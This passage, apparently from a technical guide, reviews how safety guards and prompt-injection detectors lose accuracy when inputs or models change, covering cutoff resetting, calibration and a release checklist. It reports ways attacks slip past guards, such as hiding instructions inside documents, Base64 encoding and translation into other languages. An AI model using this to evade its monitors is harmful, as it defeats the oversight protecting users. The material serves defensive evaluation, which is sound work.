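| Scores rank inputs poorly | Detection stays too low after resetting the cutoff to the intended FPR, usually with a lower AUROC | A new or retrained guard |
| Scores are wrong as probabilities | The share of harmful inputs at each score differs from the score, although the ranking holds | Recalibration |
| Only the cutoff is misplaced | The FPR has moved, but detection is good enough after resetting the cutoff | A new cutoff |

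### Telling the three problems apart

An evaluator first measures the FPR and detection rate of the frozen cutoff, the one already in use, on labelled examples of the new inputs. The evaluator then uses half of the new benign inputs to set a second cutoff that flags the intended share of them, and measures both rates on the remaining inputs. If detection is good enough with the second cutoff, the guard only needed a new cutoff. If detection is still too low at the highest FPR the deployer can accept, changing the cutoff won't solve the problem.

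Resetting the cutoff nearly always restores the FPR, so the result to look at afterward is detection. In *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026), cutoffs carried from one image benchmark to another gave FPRs from roughly 1% to 22% in one direction and 3% to 100% in the other. Resetting them on the new benign inputs met the 5% FPR target in all 16 configurations of each of two models. But average detection after the reset was 13% for one model and 7% for the other, about 97% of the highest rate any cutoff could achieve at that FPR.

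Calibration needs a separate check, because a guard's scores can become inaccurate as probabilities on new inputs even if they still rank those inputs well. *CorrectGuard* (2026) describes models that estimate whether a guard's decision is correct. On datasets they weren't trained on, these models still ranked correct decisions above wrong ones, but even the best had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 20.6%.

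The recalibration slope, the value of a that Platt scaling would fit on the new inputs, is a useful measure. Accurate probabilities have a slope of 1 and a constant b of zero. A slope between 0 and 1 means the scores are too extreme. A slope near 0 means the scores barely distinguish harmful inputs from harmless ones, and recalibration can't fix that. If only the share of harmful inputs has changed, the correction for prevalence is enough. A team that only blocks inputs at a fixed FPR can skip this check.

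*What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (Barrios and Barrios, 2026) gives an example of a misplaced cutoff. A user asks for camera settings to photograph moving trains, in one case from above a rail yard and in the other while standing on the track. The model Qwen3.5-2B scored the first scene 8.5% and the second 26.9%. It ranked the scenes correctly but labelled both safe because its cutoff was 50%. A cutoff of 20% would have labelled both correctly.

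They also worked out how much a better cutoff could gain over a whole benchmark of such pairs. Let A be the accuracy at the current cutoff, A* the accuracy at the best single cutoff, and R the share of pairs in which the unsafe scene scores higher. Then

R − A = (A* − A) + (AUROC − A*) + (R − AUROC)

A new cutoff can recover the first term. The second term comes from overlap between safe and unsafe scores. The third arises when scenes are ordered correctly within a pair but not across pairs, for example because some questions raise the scores of both scenes. For 14 open models on one benchmark, the medians of the three terms were 4.1, 5.5 and 3.4 percentage points. For the two models that ranked scenes best, a cutoff chosen on half of the data would have closed 32% to 45% of the total gap on the other half.

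Some of the overlap term is expected even without a fault, because AUROC is normally higher than accuracy at the best cutoff. With normally distributed scores, the difference is about 8 points when AUROC is between 0.77 and 0.90. So a fall in AUROC can't be compared point for point with a fall in accuracy or F1.

### Frozen and re-tuned cutoffs in one study

Luo and colleagues studied a method that scores a prompt from a language model's internal attention patterns, before the model writes anything. They trained it on 2,000 prompts from BeaverTails. They tested it on other BeaverTails prompts, on paraphrases and machine translations of those prompts, and on WildJailbreak, a separate dataset of jailbreak-style prompts. The table compares a fixed cutoff of 0.5 with one re-tuned on a labelled subset of the new inputs.

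| Test prompts | AUROC | ECE | Slope | F1, frozen | F1, re-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 0.985 | 4.5% | 0.54 | 0.925 | 0.937 |
| Round-trip translation to English | 0.987 | 4.1% | 0.76 | 0.950 | 0.950 |
| Paraphrases | 0.858 | 20.3% | 0.32 | 0.734 | 0.769 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.850 | 36.6% | 0.51 | 0.559 | 0.664 |
| Chinese | 0.802 | 24.7% | 0.43 | 0.731 | 0.719 |
| French | 0.778 | 23.2% | 0.42 | 0.688 | 0.749 |

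Luo and colleagues fitted Platt scaling on BeaverTails and applied it to every test set. ECE fell to 0.9% on BeaverTails and 14.6% on WildJailbreak, but rose from 4.1% to 17.1% on the round-trip prompts, where the scores were already well calibrated. Calibrating on the original data also doesn't make a cutoff carry over to new data. In *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, FPR still rose from one benchmark to the other after the scores were calibrated.

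Re-tuning can also make the cutoff slightly worse, as it did for Chinese, probably because the labelled slice didn't represent the other prompts well.

Luo and colleagues conclude that cutoffs fail before rankings do, because F1 fell further than AUROC. This is weak evidence, since the two metrics are on different scales and F1 also depends on the share of harmful prompts. When Luo and colleagues weighted both datasets to be half harmful, a cutoff tuned on BeaverTails had an F1 of 0.790 on WildJailbreak. The best possible cutoff had an F1 of 0.796, so changing the cutoff could have improved F1 by only 0.006.

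The cutoff was badly misplaced at a strict false positive rate (FPR). A cutoff set for a 1% FPR on 500 safe prompts flagged only 0.2% of the benign WildJailbreak prompts and caught 3% of the harmful ones, while the best cutoff for a 1% FPR would have caught 25%. The test therefore has to use the FPR planned for deployment. Even 25% is low, so a team that needs a 1% FPR would need both a new cutoff and a better guard.

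Some changes to the input destroy the ranking. When Luo and colleagues encoded every prompt in Base64, which turns text into strings of letters and digits, AUROC fell to 0.51, which is close to chance. Platt scaling still reduced ECE from 71% to 28%, so a lower calibration error doesn't show that a guard works again.

Results on the original data did not predict which classifiers would do best on new inputs. Luo and colleagues trained three kinds of classifier on the same internal signals, and all three had an AUROC of about 0.98 on BeaverTails, but their averages over the changed prompts were 0.75, 0.64 and 0.55.

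Detection rates also depend on whether a test counts all harmful requests or only the attacks that succeed. Luo and colleagues added jailbreak wording to 100 harmful requests, and Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 27 of them. At a cutoff with a 5.7% FPR, the score blocked 42.5% of the failed attacks but only 14.8% of the successful ones. The size of the gap is uncertain because only 27 attacks succeeded, but its direction was the same with other internal signals and with a second judge. A score can therefore be good at recognising harmful requests but predict poorly which ones will succeed. A team that mainly cares about successful attacks should measure detection on those separately.

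### Three injection detectors with frozen cutoffs

Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, ran a frozen-cutoff test on three released prompt-injection detectors: the second version of ProtectAI's detector, and the 86-million- and 22-million-parameter versions of PromptGuard 2. Biswas set each cutoff to flag 1% of 399 benign prompts, which gave cutoffs of 0.028, 0.004 and 0.021, and applied them unchanged to four other test sets. One set contained jailbreak prompts, one contained harmless prompts with words typical of attacks, and two contained instructions hidden in emails and tables. Of the hidden instructions, 60 inserted scams or misinformation, and 150 hijacked the model's output, for example by making the model answer in another language.

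Miss rates ranged from 1% to 97%, but false positive rates changed too. The larger PromptGuard 2 had the 1% miss rate on jailbreaks, where it also flagged 17% of benign prompts. The three detectors flagged 46%, 19% and 13% of the harmless prompts with attack-like words. The cutoffs were poor from the start, since the detectors missed 53% to 84% of attacks on the test set used to choose them.

Biswas then reset the cutoffs to a 1% FPR on the new benign inputs.

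| Detector | New inputs | AUROC | FPR, frozen | Missed, frozen | Missed, reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI | Jailbreaks | 0.986 | 1.3% | 14% | 14% |
| ProtectAI | Harmful text in documents | 0.444 | 39.7% | 65% | 98% |
| ProtectAI | Hijacks in documents | 0.424 | 39.7% | 69% | 99% |
| PromptGuard 2 86M | Harmful text in documents | 0.894 | 14.5% | 22% | 68% |
| PromptGuard 2 86M | Hijacks in documents | 0.625 | 14.5% | 69% | 96% |
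| PromptGuard 2 22M | Hijacks in documents | 0.585 | 2.7% | 97% | 100% |

On documents, resetting the cutoff raised the miss rates. ProtectAI's frozen cutoff flagged 40% of benign documents, and lowering that to 1% required a cutoff so high that the detector caught almost nothing. Its AUROC on documents was below 0.5, so no cutoff could have worked well. In a follow-up test, ProtectAI's detector gave harmlessly worded hijack instructions an average score of 0.52 on their own but 0.07 inside a document, so the surrounding text seems to keep it from detecting the instruction.

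Biswas attributes all the failures on documents to a loss of ranking ability, but this doesn't fit the larger PromptGuard 2 on harmful text. Its AUROC was 0.894. If its scores were normally distributed, that would give about 29% detection at a 1% FPR, close to the 32% it achieved. A deployer who could accept a 14.5% FPR would catch 78% of these attacks, so the allowed FPR matters as much as the ranking.

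Biswas also prompted a general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-7B, to act as a detector. It had an AUROC of 0.909 on hijacks, but at its frozen cutoff it missed 80.5% of them and flagged only 0.1% of benign documents. Biswas attributes this entirely to a misplaced cutoff. A lower cutoff would help, but the comparison of reset cutoffs covers only the three released detectors, not Qwen. If scores were normally distributed, an AUROC of 0.909 would give about 33% detection at a 1% FPR, so a reset might still leave more than half of the hijacks undetected.

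The exact rates may not carry over to real documents. All the hidden instructions came from one benchmark and sat at the end of the text, the median input was only 19 tokens, and about four benign prompts determined each frozen cutoff. Still, missing nearly all hijacks after a reset is too large a failure for these limits to explain, at least on inputs like these.

### Near-certain misses

When the detectors missed an attack, they gave it a score close to zero. Biswas measures this with severity, which is one minus the average score of the missed attacks. Severity was between 0.99 and 1 wherever there were at least ten misses.

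Most of that follows from the low cutoffs, as Biswas acknowledges. With a cutoff of 0.004, for example, every missed attack scores below 0.004, so its severity must be above 0.996. The missed attacks still tended to score well below the cutoffs, averaging about 0.001 to 0.007. Sending inputs with middling scores to human reviewers would not have caught them.

Many of the missed attacks worked. Biswas gave the hidden instructions to two open models with no other protection, and the models followed 41% and 43% of them. For ProtectAI and the larger PromptGuard 2, the missed attacks succeeded about as often as the caught ones. In Luo and colleagues' study, by contrast, guards were less likely to catch successful attacks. Neither study found that a guard was better at catching successful attacks than failed ones.

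### Why pooled ECE gave no warning

Biswas calculated ECE from scores instead of confidence, comparing each bin's average score with its share of attacks. If a bin holds n of the N inputs, it contributes

(n / N) × |average score − share of attacks| = |sum of scores − number of attacks| / N

A missed attack with a score near zero adds one to its bin's count of attacks and almost nothing to the bin's sum of scores. This changes the bin's contribution to the pooled ECE by at most 1/N, so m such misses can add at most m/N. When attacks are rare, m/N is tiny, however close to zero the scores are.

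The larger PromptGuard 2 had a pooled ECE of 6.2% on harmful text in documents, which would pass many calibration checks. On the attacks alone, the error was 90.7%, because the average attack scored only 0.093. Attacks made up 60 of the 838 inputs (7.2%), so they could add at most 7.2 percentage points to the pooled ECE. With an error of 90.7%, they would add about 6.5 points, so they probably account for nearly all of the pooled error.

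In traffic where 0.1% of inputs are attacks, the attacks could add at most 0.1 percentage points to the pooled expected calibration error (ECE). A guard that scored every input zero would have a pooled ECE of 0.1% but would catch no attacks.

The attack-only error has the opposite weakness, because it can be high even when scores are perfectly calibrated. If 1% of inputs are harmful and a guard gives every input a score of 0.01, its probabilities are accurate but its attack-only error is 99%. The error shows how low attacks score, but not whether the cause is poor calibration or poor ranking. In the PromptGuard 2 result above, the detector caught 78% of the attacks despite the 90.7% error, because most of them scored above its cutoff of 0.004. Neither pooled ECE nor the attack-only error can therefore replace a miss rate.

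### No false alarms in calibration, many on new replies

*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* tested a guard for email agents that measures how closely a reply resembles the emails the agent has retrieved. A close resemblance may mean that the agent is copying a hidden instruction and passing it on to the next agent, or it may mean that the user asked for a quotation.

The study set a separate cutoff for each of two models that wrote the replies, using 192 legitimate replies per model, none of which were flagged. On 192 new legitimate replies per model, the cutoffs flagged 15 (7.8%) for GPT-6 Luna and 69 (35.9%) for GPT-6.1 Sol. Zero false positives in 192 independent replies would normally rule out a false positive rate above about 1.5%, so chance is a poor explanation for the increase.

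Both the wording of the requests and the format of the retrieved emails had changed, so we can't tell from the study which change caused the false alarms. An earlier version of the experiment used the same request templates for the calibration and test replies and produced no false alarms on the test replies. A random split of one dataset would have missed the problem in the same way.

The guard also ranked replies poorly. Luna wrote 19 replies that passed on a hidden instruction which the next two agents both followed, and the AUROC for these replies against the legitimate ones was 0.64. The default cutoff of 0.5 caught 11 of the 19 but flagged 70 of the 192 new legitimate replies. The stricter cutoff caught one of the 19. The guard needs information about what the user asked for, because a legitimate quotation is supposed to overlap with its source.

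### A test plan

A good set of benign test inputs draws on several sources, including real traffic if possible, because cutoffs set on curated prompts often flag too much real traffic. Each source is kept separate, and whole sources or templates are held out when the cutoff is set. Shire and Kim tested their DistilBERT injection detector in four subject areas at a cutoff of 0.5, with 250 benign prompts and 250 attacks in each.

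| Subject | FPR | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.2% | 99.9% |
| Finance | 1.0% | 100% |
| Law | 25.4% | 99.2% |
| Code | 2.9% | 43.5% |

The overall F1 of 0.889 masks two opposite problems, false alarms on legal text and misses on code. A higher cutoff might reduce the false alarms, but it would increase the misses. The result for legal text had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across training runs. The test would need to reset the cutoff for each subject separately to show whether either has a ranking problem.

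Each source also needs enough independent benign examples. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) puts the minimum for 95% confidence at 59 for a 5% cutoff and 299 for a 1% cutoff. Meeting this minimum doesn't show that the cutoff will detect enough attacks.

**Harmful inputs.** A comparison should report every attack family and type of harm separately at the planned FPR. With a 5% FPR budget on Llama-2, Tehabsim and colleagues found that MTK caught 96% of jailbreaks collected from real users but only 3% of requests translated into Zulu. The detection rate for a family can be estimated to within about 14 percentage points from 50 attacks, and to within about 7 from 200.

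Cutoffs should be tested on both harmful and benign inputs in each language that users write in. In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026), 25 decision models were all less accurate in 13 other languages than in English, but their confidence fell only about half as much as their accuracy. The paper recommends setting cutoffs or temperatures for each language on a few hundred labelled items.

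The changes were smaller for the agent guards in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026). Among the six smaller guards, translation into French changed about 0.8% of decisions and translation into Amharic about 3.2%, beyond the changes a control produced. One adjustment would not work for all guards, because one guard missed more attacks in low-resource languages while two others blocked more in Swahili and Amharic.

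Human translations are safer for this test. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* warns that test sets translated by language models understate the loss. Machine translation can also reverse the ranking. Luo and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.228 in Japanese and traced it to translation software that had made the prompts unusually alike.

Tests should apply every change of format or language to harmful and benign inputs alike, or a classifier can use the change itself as a shortcut. When Luo and colleagues encoded only the harmful prompts, AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.89, but it was at chance when they encoded both kinds. A simple measure of how evenly the characters were distributed reached an AUROC of at least 0.997 when only the harmful prompts were encoded. Barrios and Barrios found a similar flaw in a published image benchmark, where calling every image with a side longer than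 640 pixels "unsafe" gave the right label 82.3% of the time.

The results should include the FPR at the frozen cutoff for each benign source. For each harm family and language, they should include the number of examples and the detection rate at both the frozen cutoff and a cutoff reset to give the planned FPR. If resetting the cutoff fixes the results for one language or subject but worsens them for another, the guard may need separate cutoffs, and the system would then have to recognise which kind of input it has received. *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (2026) recommends a cutoff for each language in ordinary text classification, but notes that automatic language identification is less reliable for low-resource languages.

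## Resetting the cutoff after a model update

A cutoff can also become unsuitable when the traffic stays the same, because it applies only to the score scale of one version of a guard. Retraining the guard changes that scale, so a harmless prompt that used to score 0.4 may now score 0.6, even if the new version ranks prompts better. Updating the protected model can also change a probe's scores, even if the probe isn't retrained, because the updated model has different internal states.

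### Why AUROC misses the change

If an update adds the same amount to every score, the order and AUROC stay the same, but more benign inputs reach the cutoff. Adding 0.1 to the scores of the ten example prompts raises one benign prompt from 0.41 to 0.51. At a cutoff of 0.5, the guard now flags two of the five benign prompts instead of one, while AUROC is still 0.88.

A shift in benign scores changes the FPR by a larger factor when the cutoff is stricter. If benign scores follow a normal distribution, an upward shift of half a standard deviation raises a 5% FPR to 12.6% (2.5 times as high) and a 1% FPR to 3.4% (3.4 times as high). A downward shift of the same size cuts a 1% FPR to 0.24%, but if the attacks' scores fell too, the guard now misses more of them.

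### Sixteen updates with a frozen cutoff

Shire and Kim measured the effect on real updates in their November 2026 study of probes with cutoffs frozen at a 1% FPR. Each probe was a linear classifier that read one layer of the model, averaged over the prompt. They trained each probe five times and repeated the measurement over 1,000 random splits of the benign prompts.

The study covers 16 public updates, two of them tested on two datasets, for a total of 18 test cells. The FPR at least doubled in ten cells, fell by at least half in one, and stayed between those limits in seven. The table shows eight of the 18 cells. A base model has only learned to continue text, while an instruct model has had further training to follow instructions. The detection rates come from two datasets, so only the changes within a row are comparable.

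| Update | FPR multiplied by | Detection before | Detection after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1, base to instruct | 17.4 | 39.6% | 79.1% | 0.917 | 0.911 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base to instruct | 6.8 | 41.3% | 68.1% | 0.920 | 0.921 |
| OLMo 2 7B, base to first tuned version | 5.9 | 71.0% | 89.8% | 0.973 | 0.976 |
| Llama 3 8B to 3.1, base | 3.2 | 42.0% | 57.0% | 0.916 | 0.916 |
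| Llama 3 8B to 3.1, instruct | 2.3 | 77.3% | 83.9% | 0.981 | 0.981 |
| Phi-3 mini to Phi-3.5 mini | 1.2 | 73.2% | 74.1% | 0.978 | 0.977 |
| Tulu 3 8B, last training step | 0.9 | 82.8% | 81.4% | 0.987 | 0.987 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 73.8% | 36.5% | 0.978 | 0.973 |

The first row shows the rise from 1.01% to 15.12% mentioned at the start. The factor is 17.4 rather than 15 because it averages the ratios from all the random splits. Detection doubled in the same update, so a team that tracked only detection would have recorded a big improvement.

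The last row shows a more dangerous failure. The FPR fell to about a twentieth of its old value, and the share of harmful prompts the probe caught fell from 74% to 37%. Users complain when a guard blocks too much, but few will report harmful prompts that it lets through. This was the only cell of its kind, and the update also changed the model's settings for handling long text, so the result is weak evidence of how common such failures are.

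No cell's AUROC moved by more than 0.0058. Shire and Kim also tried a rule from an earlier benchmark of probes, which raises an alarm if AUROC drops by 0.05 or ends up below 0.70. The rule raised no alarms in the 18 cells. Comparing the models' internal states directly worked no better. For the Llama 3 to 3.1 base update, a standard measure of similarity between the two models was at least 0.993 out of 1 at every layer tested, yet the FPR tripled.

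### Which updates need a check

Eight of the nine cells in the study's first group failed, and most of those were updates from a base model to an instruct model. In the second group, mostly updates from one tuned model to the next, three of nine failed. Shire and Kim don't attribute the difference to the kind of update, because the two groups also differ in format. Models in the first group received the bare prompt, while instruct models in the second received it in their usual chat format. A concurrent anonymous study that Shire and Kim cite did find that later updates are safer.

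It is also hard to predict whether an update will raise or lower the FPR. When the second group's probes read only the last position of the formatted prompt, the Llama 3 to 3.1 instruct update at least halved the FPR instead of doubling it. That test also used a newly selected layer for each probe, so the reading position may not be the only cause.

Small updates can raise the FPR as much as large ones. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral 7B separately on a safety dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, and a general instruction dataset, Alpaca. After only 25 training steps, the FPR at the worst layer was 21 times its target with the safety data and 1.6 times with the general data. Further training did not make it worse. They did only one training run per dataset, so the exact factors could easily change, but a safety team that fine-tunes its own model with safety data should expect to need a new cutoff.

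An update can also raise false positives more on harmless prompts that sound dangerous than on ordinary ones, so the two should be counted separately. With Phi-3.5 mini, the FPR on ordinary prompts rose by a factor of only 1.2, but the probe flagged the dangerous-sounding prompts 2.2 times as often as before.

A looser cutoff reduces the problem but does not remove it. With a 5% target, the FPR doubled in five cells and halved in one, which is expected if the same shift multiplies a larger FPR by less. However, the 5% target did worse in a second test, in which an update failed if the FPR missed its target by more than it already had across random splits before the update. Of the seven updates tested on the Aegis dataset, two failed with a 1% target and six with a 5% target.

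### A check without new labels

After an update, the deployer can run the old benign prompts through the new model. This benign reference set needs no new labelling, since harmless prompts remain harmless. Shire and Kim's check uses only the mean and standard deviation of the set's scores. Let T be the cutoff, μ₀ and σ₀ the mean and standard deviation before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ the same quantities afterwards. If benign scores are roughly normal, the FPR has changed by a factor of about

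G = [1 − Φ((T − μ₁) / σ₁)] / [1 − Φ((T − μ₀) / σ₀)]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The check raises an alarm if G is at least 2 or at most 0.5.

For example, if benign scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a cutoff of 2.33 gives a 1% FPR. If an update moves the mean to 0.4, G is 2.7. If it also widens the standard deviation to 1.2, G is 5.4. The spread also mattered in the real updates. Across 63 combinations of update and layer in the second group, estimates that used both changes were within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change in FPR in 90% of cases, compared with 73% for estimates that used only the shift in the mean.

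Shire and Kim tested the check on 156 combinations of update and layer from the first group. They counted a combination as damaged if the FPR on other benign prompts had at least doubled or halved.

| Check | Damaged cases flagged | Undamaged cases passed |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC rule | 1.9% | 100% |
| Mean and spread of benign scores | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Counting flags on the reference set | 93.6% | 88.6% |
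| General test for a changed score distribution | 96.6% | 54.3% |

The general test (Kolmogorov–Smirnov) detects nearly all the damaging updates but also flags almost half of the harmless ones, because scores can change a lot without many benign prompts crossing the cutoff.

Counting flags works about as well as the formula and is probably the better default, since it makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. Many language-model guards give nearly all inputs a score close to 0 or 1, which a normal curve describes badly. The formula may help when the reference set is small. With 1,000 prompts and a 1% FPR, a count depends on about ten prompts, while the mean and standard deviation use them all. Neither method is exact, and for the Qwen2.5 update, the formula caught on average only one of about three damaged layers.

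Both methods also leave out attacks. An update that lowered the scores of harmful prompts but left benign scores unchanged would pass either check, so the deployer has to keep a labelled set of harmful prompts as well.

### Resetting on the benign reference set

The fix is to find the cutoff that flags 1% of the reference set under the new model. Shire and Kim did this with 1,000 stored prompts in the nine cells of the first group. Averaged over the random splits, the FPR returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. A single reset is less precise, because with 1,000 prompts chance alone could leave the true FPR at 0.5% or 1.5%.

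As with changed inputs, detection is the figure to check after a reset. The Mistral base-to-instruct update raised detection from 40% to 79%, but resetting the cutoff lowered it to 35%, so the apparent improvement had come entirely from flagging more. For the other updates, detection after a reset was close to its old level or higher.

The deployer has to keep the text of the prompts, because it can't tell from the old scores alone where those prompts fall on the new scale. The prompts also have to resemble the ones used to choose the original cutoff. The deployer has to protect the set from tampering, because anyone who can add high-scoring prompts to it can raise the cutoff.

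Other repairs avoid storing prompts or try to save the old cutoff, but they did worse. One sets the cutoff to flag the same share of unlabelled traffic as before the update. This held the FPR within 9% of its target when 1% of traffic was harmful both before and after the update. If harmful prompts rose to 5% of traffic in the meantime, they made up most of the flagged traffic, so the cutoff rose and detection fell to between 21% and 32%.

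Another repair keeps the old cutoff and translates the new model's internal states into the old model's. With the simpler of two translation methods, the FPR was off by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 cases, and with the other, in 13. AUROC stayed high throughout, so anyone checking only AUROC would have thought the repair had worked.

Shire and Kim tested only probes, on open models of up to 9 billion parameters. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network gave similar results, with the FPR at least doubling in seven of the nine first-group cells. The frequencies may well differ for larger models or other guards, but the repair should work for any guard that returns scores, because it relies only on their order.

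### One scale for every release

Resetting one cutoff is enough for a team that runs its own guard and uses it in one place. A vendor's customers, however, may have chosen hundreds of different cutoffs for blocking, review or logging, and every retrained version would invalidate them all. Cisco gives the example of a customer who chose to flag about 1 in 1,000 requests. Without a correction, retraining could raise that rate to 1 in 200 or lower it to 1 in 20,000, and the customer would get no warning.

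The company's solution, as Berlin (2026) describes it in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, is to give customers a score that stands for a false-positive rate. The vendor fixes the scale once:

| Calibrated score used as cutoff | FPR |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10% |
| 0.30 | 1% |
| 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 0.70 | 0.01% |
| 0.85 | 0.001% |
| 0.95 | 0.0001% |

Between 10% and 0.01%, the scale follows the formula

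calibrated score = −0.1 − 0.2 × log₁₀(FPR)

so each step of 0.2 makes false alarms ten times rarer. For each release, the vendor scores a large benign set with the new version and sorts the results. The k-th highest of n scores corresponds to an FPR of about k/n, which the fixed scale turns into a calibrated score. Interpolation fills in the scores between those points, and the vendor ships the finished conversion with the guard as a file of under 200 kilobytes.

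Suppose a raw-score cutoff of 0.62 used to flag 0.1% of benign inputs, and the retrained version flags the same share at 0.81. Rescaling maps both raw scores to 0.50, so a customer who blocks at 0.50 doesn't need to change anything.

A score of 0.5 means something different here than under probability calibration, where half the inputs with that score are harmful. On Berlin's scale, one benign input in 1,000 scores 0.5 or higher, and the share of harmful inputs among all inputs scoring that high could be anything. The vendor therefore needs no examples of attacks to fit the scale, and a change in how common attacks are doesn't affect it. But the scale doesn't measure how well the classifier detects attacks. A new version that was much worse at catching them would still convert to the same scale, so Berlin treats detection at a fixed FPR as a separate test that a release has to pass.

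False alarms from several detectors still add up on this scale, so Cisco advises measuring the FPR of any combination separately.

### How accurate is the fixed scale?

Berlin tested the method on a public set of 284,807 credit-card transactions, of which 492 were fraudulent, using a simple linear classifier as the detector. The conversion used 59,706 legitimate transactions, and the check used another 139,315. The last column of the table gives the typical error from chance alone with samples of this size.

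| Calibrated score | Target FPR | Measured FPR | Relative error | Typical chance error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10% | 10.053% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| 0.30 | 1% | 1.023% | 2.2% | 5% |
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 0.1005% | 0.5% | 15% |
| 0.70 | 0.01% | 0.0093% | 7.2% | 49% |

All four errors are much smaller than chance would normally produce, so a different random split would probably give larger ones. A vendor with this much benign data should expect to miss a 0.1% target by about 15%, which is still good enough for most purposes.

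The last row is doubtful for another reason. It rests on 13 false alarms, but the paper's limitations section states that 24 of the legitimate transactions used for fitting share the highest score. These two statements can't both describe the same detector, because with 24 transactions tied at the highest score, the lowest FPR above zero would be 0.04%, and no cutoff would give 0.01%.

Berlin's test also leaves out model updates, which the method is designed to handle. It used one release of one detector, so no retraining took place between fitting and checking. The stability across releases follows from the design, as long as the benign inputs stay the same. If legitimate users change their behaviour, every cutoff on the scale drifts, and the vendor has to refit the scale on newer data.

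Fraud data can't show how well the method would handle tied scores from a language-model guard. Berlin chose a linear detector partly because boosted trees, a common alternative, produce scores that bunch together at FPRs around 0.1% and cut off the rest of the curve. Guards that give many inputs a score of almost exactly 1 would have the same problem, and Berlin's scale places the usual cutoff for blocking at an FPR of 0.1%.

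### Hosted services that change their models

Customers of a hosted moderation service can't freeze the guard themselves, and they may not learn that it has changed. Perspective API, a Google service that scores text for toxicity, is the best-documented case. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023), Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues rescored the prompts in RealToxicityPrompts, which came with Perspective scores from 2020 or earlier. At the same cutoff of 0.5, the number of prompts classified as toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676.

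The prompts had no independent labels, so nobody can say how much of the drop came from fewer false alarms and how much from more misses. Still, published conclusions changed when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the old outputs of 37 language models in a public benchmark that had been running for only about six months. One OpenAI model moved from 35th to 23rd place for toxicity.

Perspective's operators had told users that they could not announce every update, and *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) reports that users could not stay on an old version. The service shuts down after 31 December 2026, and its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* rules out direct migration support. Remaining users therefore need a new classifier and a new cutoff. If they want to compare the two classifiers, they should score their reference texts with Perspective before the shutdown.

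Other providers now warn customers about stored cutoffs. OpenAI writes in its current moderation guide that it plans to keep upgrading the underlying model, so custom policies that use the scores "may need recalibration over time". OpenAI was less cautious in *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024), where it promised scores that would be "significantly more consistent across future moderation models". The two statements are compatible, but a customer with a strict limit on false positives should go by the warning.

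Mistral's *Moderation & Guardrailing* contains nearly the same warning. Mistral also lets customers set their own cutoffs in each request, which makes it easy to carry an old cutoff over to a new model. The documentation for Mistral's deprecated 2024 model and the guide for its replacement both use an example cutoff of 0.1 for sexual content and self-harm, but this doesn't show that 0.1 flags the same share of benign prompts in both models. Customers can, however, identify which version they have tested by its dated name, mistral-moderation-2603.

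Version numbers help more when customers can choose between versions. Google Cloud's *Model Armor filter version history* lists numbered releases of its prompt filter, and customers can choose which one they use. The entry for version 4, from November 2026, reports higher detection of jailbreaks and of hidden instructions. It also reports a lower FPR for conversational inputs, but not for jailbreak detection, so customers can't tell whether the jailbreak improvement came from better ranking or from flagging more inputs.

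Amazon's services show two further complications. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026) advertises numeric scores to which customers can apply their own cutoffs, with "no versions to manage". That phrase refers to the customer's saved settings and doesn't guarantee that the classifier stays the same. According to AWS's *Score definitions*, its content filters use only six severity scores, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. If an update moves many benign inputs from 0.4 to 0.6, a customer with a cutoff of 0.6 can only raise it to 0.8, which may miss far too much harmful content.

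An update can also rename the categories a guard detects. In 2024, version 7 of Amazon's image and video moderation service renamed the category "Explicit Nudity" to "Explicit" and merged drugs with tobacco. A stored rule that looked for the old name would have stopped working regardless of its cutoff. In *Testing Content Moderation version 7 and transforming the API response*, AWS told video customers to try the new version first and review both labels and scores. AWS moved accounts to the new version automatically after a deadline unless the customer asked for an extension of about a month.

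Without such notice, customers have to infer updates from their own results. In *Updates to content filtering*, a post on a Microsoft forum, Donoher (2025) reported that Azure's filter had blocked the same incident report about 60% of the time in July but consistently let it through by mid-August, with the same prompt and settings. A volunteer moderator replied that no public changelog exists for the filter's classifiers. This is one user's experience, and the reply is not an official statement, but a customer who doesn't know the release dates would have to run checks on a schedule.

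Some vendors supply a tool for resetting the cutoff. Lakera's guard has four sensitivity levels, and its simulator shows how much of a customer's past traffic each level would have flagged. The customer still has to review some of the flagged items to estimate the FPR, because the simulator gives only the flag rate.

### Release checklist

Here, "release" means any change to the guard, to the model a probe reads, or to the input format of either.

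1. Write down the exact versions of the guard, the protected model and the prompt format, and keep the old combination available. If a rollback becomes necessary, restore the old cutoff together with the old guard.
2. Run the benign reference set through the new version, in the format it will have in use, and count the flags at the current cutoff. Count ordinary prompts, harmless prompts that sound dangerous, and each language separately.
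3. Compare the result with a limit chosen in advance. Shire and Kim's limit of a doubling suits research, but a service with a firm 1% budget can't wait until the FPR reaches 2%.
4. If the FPR has moved too far, set a new cutoff on half of the reference set and confirm the FPR on the other half.
5. Measure detection on the labelled harmful set, by type of attack, and compare it with the old version at the same FPR. If detection has fallen, a new cutoff won't fix the release.
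6. Look for other numbers that depend on the old scores, such as review and logging cutoffs, a fitted temperature, the weights in a combined score, and cutoffs that customers have saved in their own requests.
7. For a hosted service, read the release notes for renamed categories, and test the new version before the provider's deadline.
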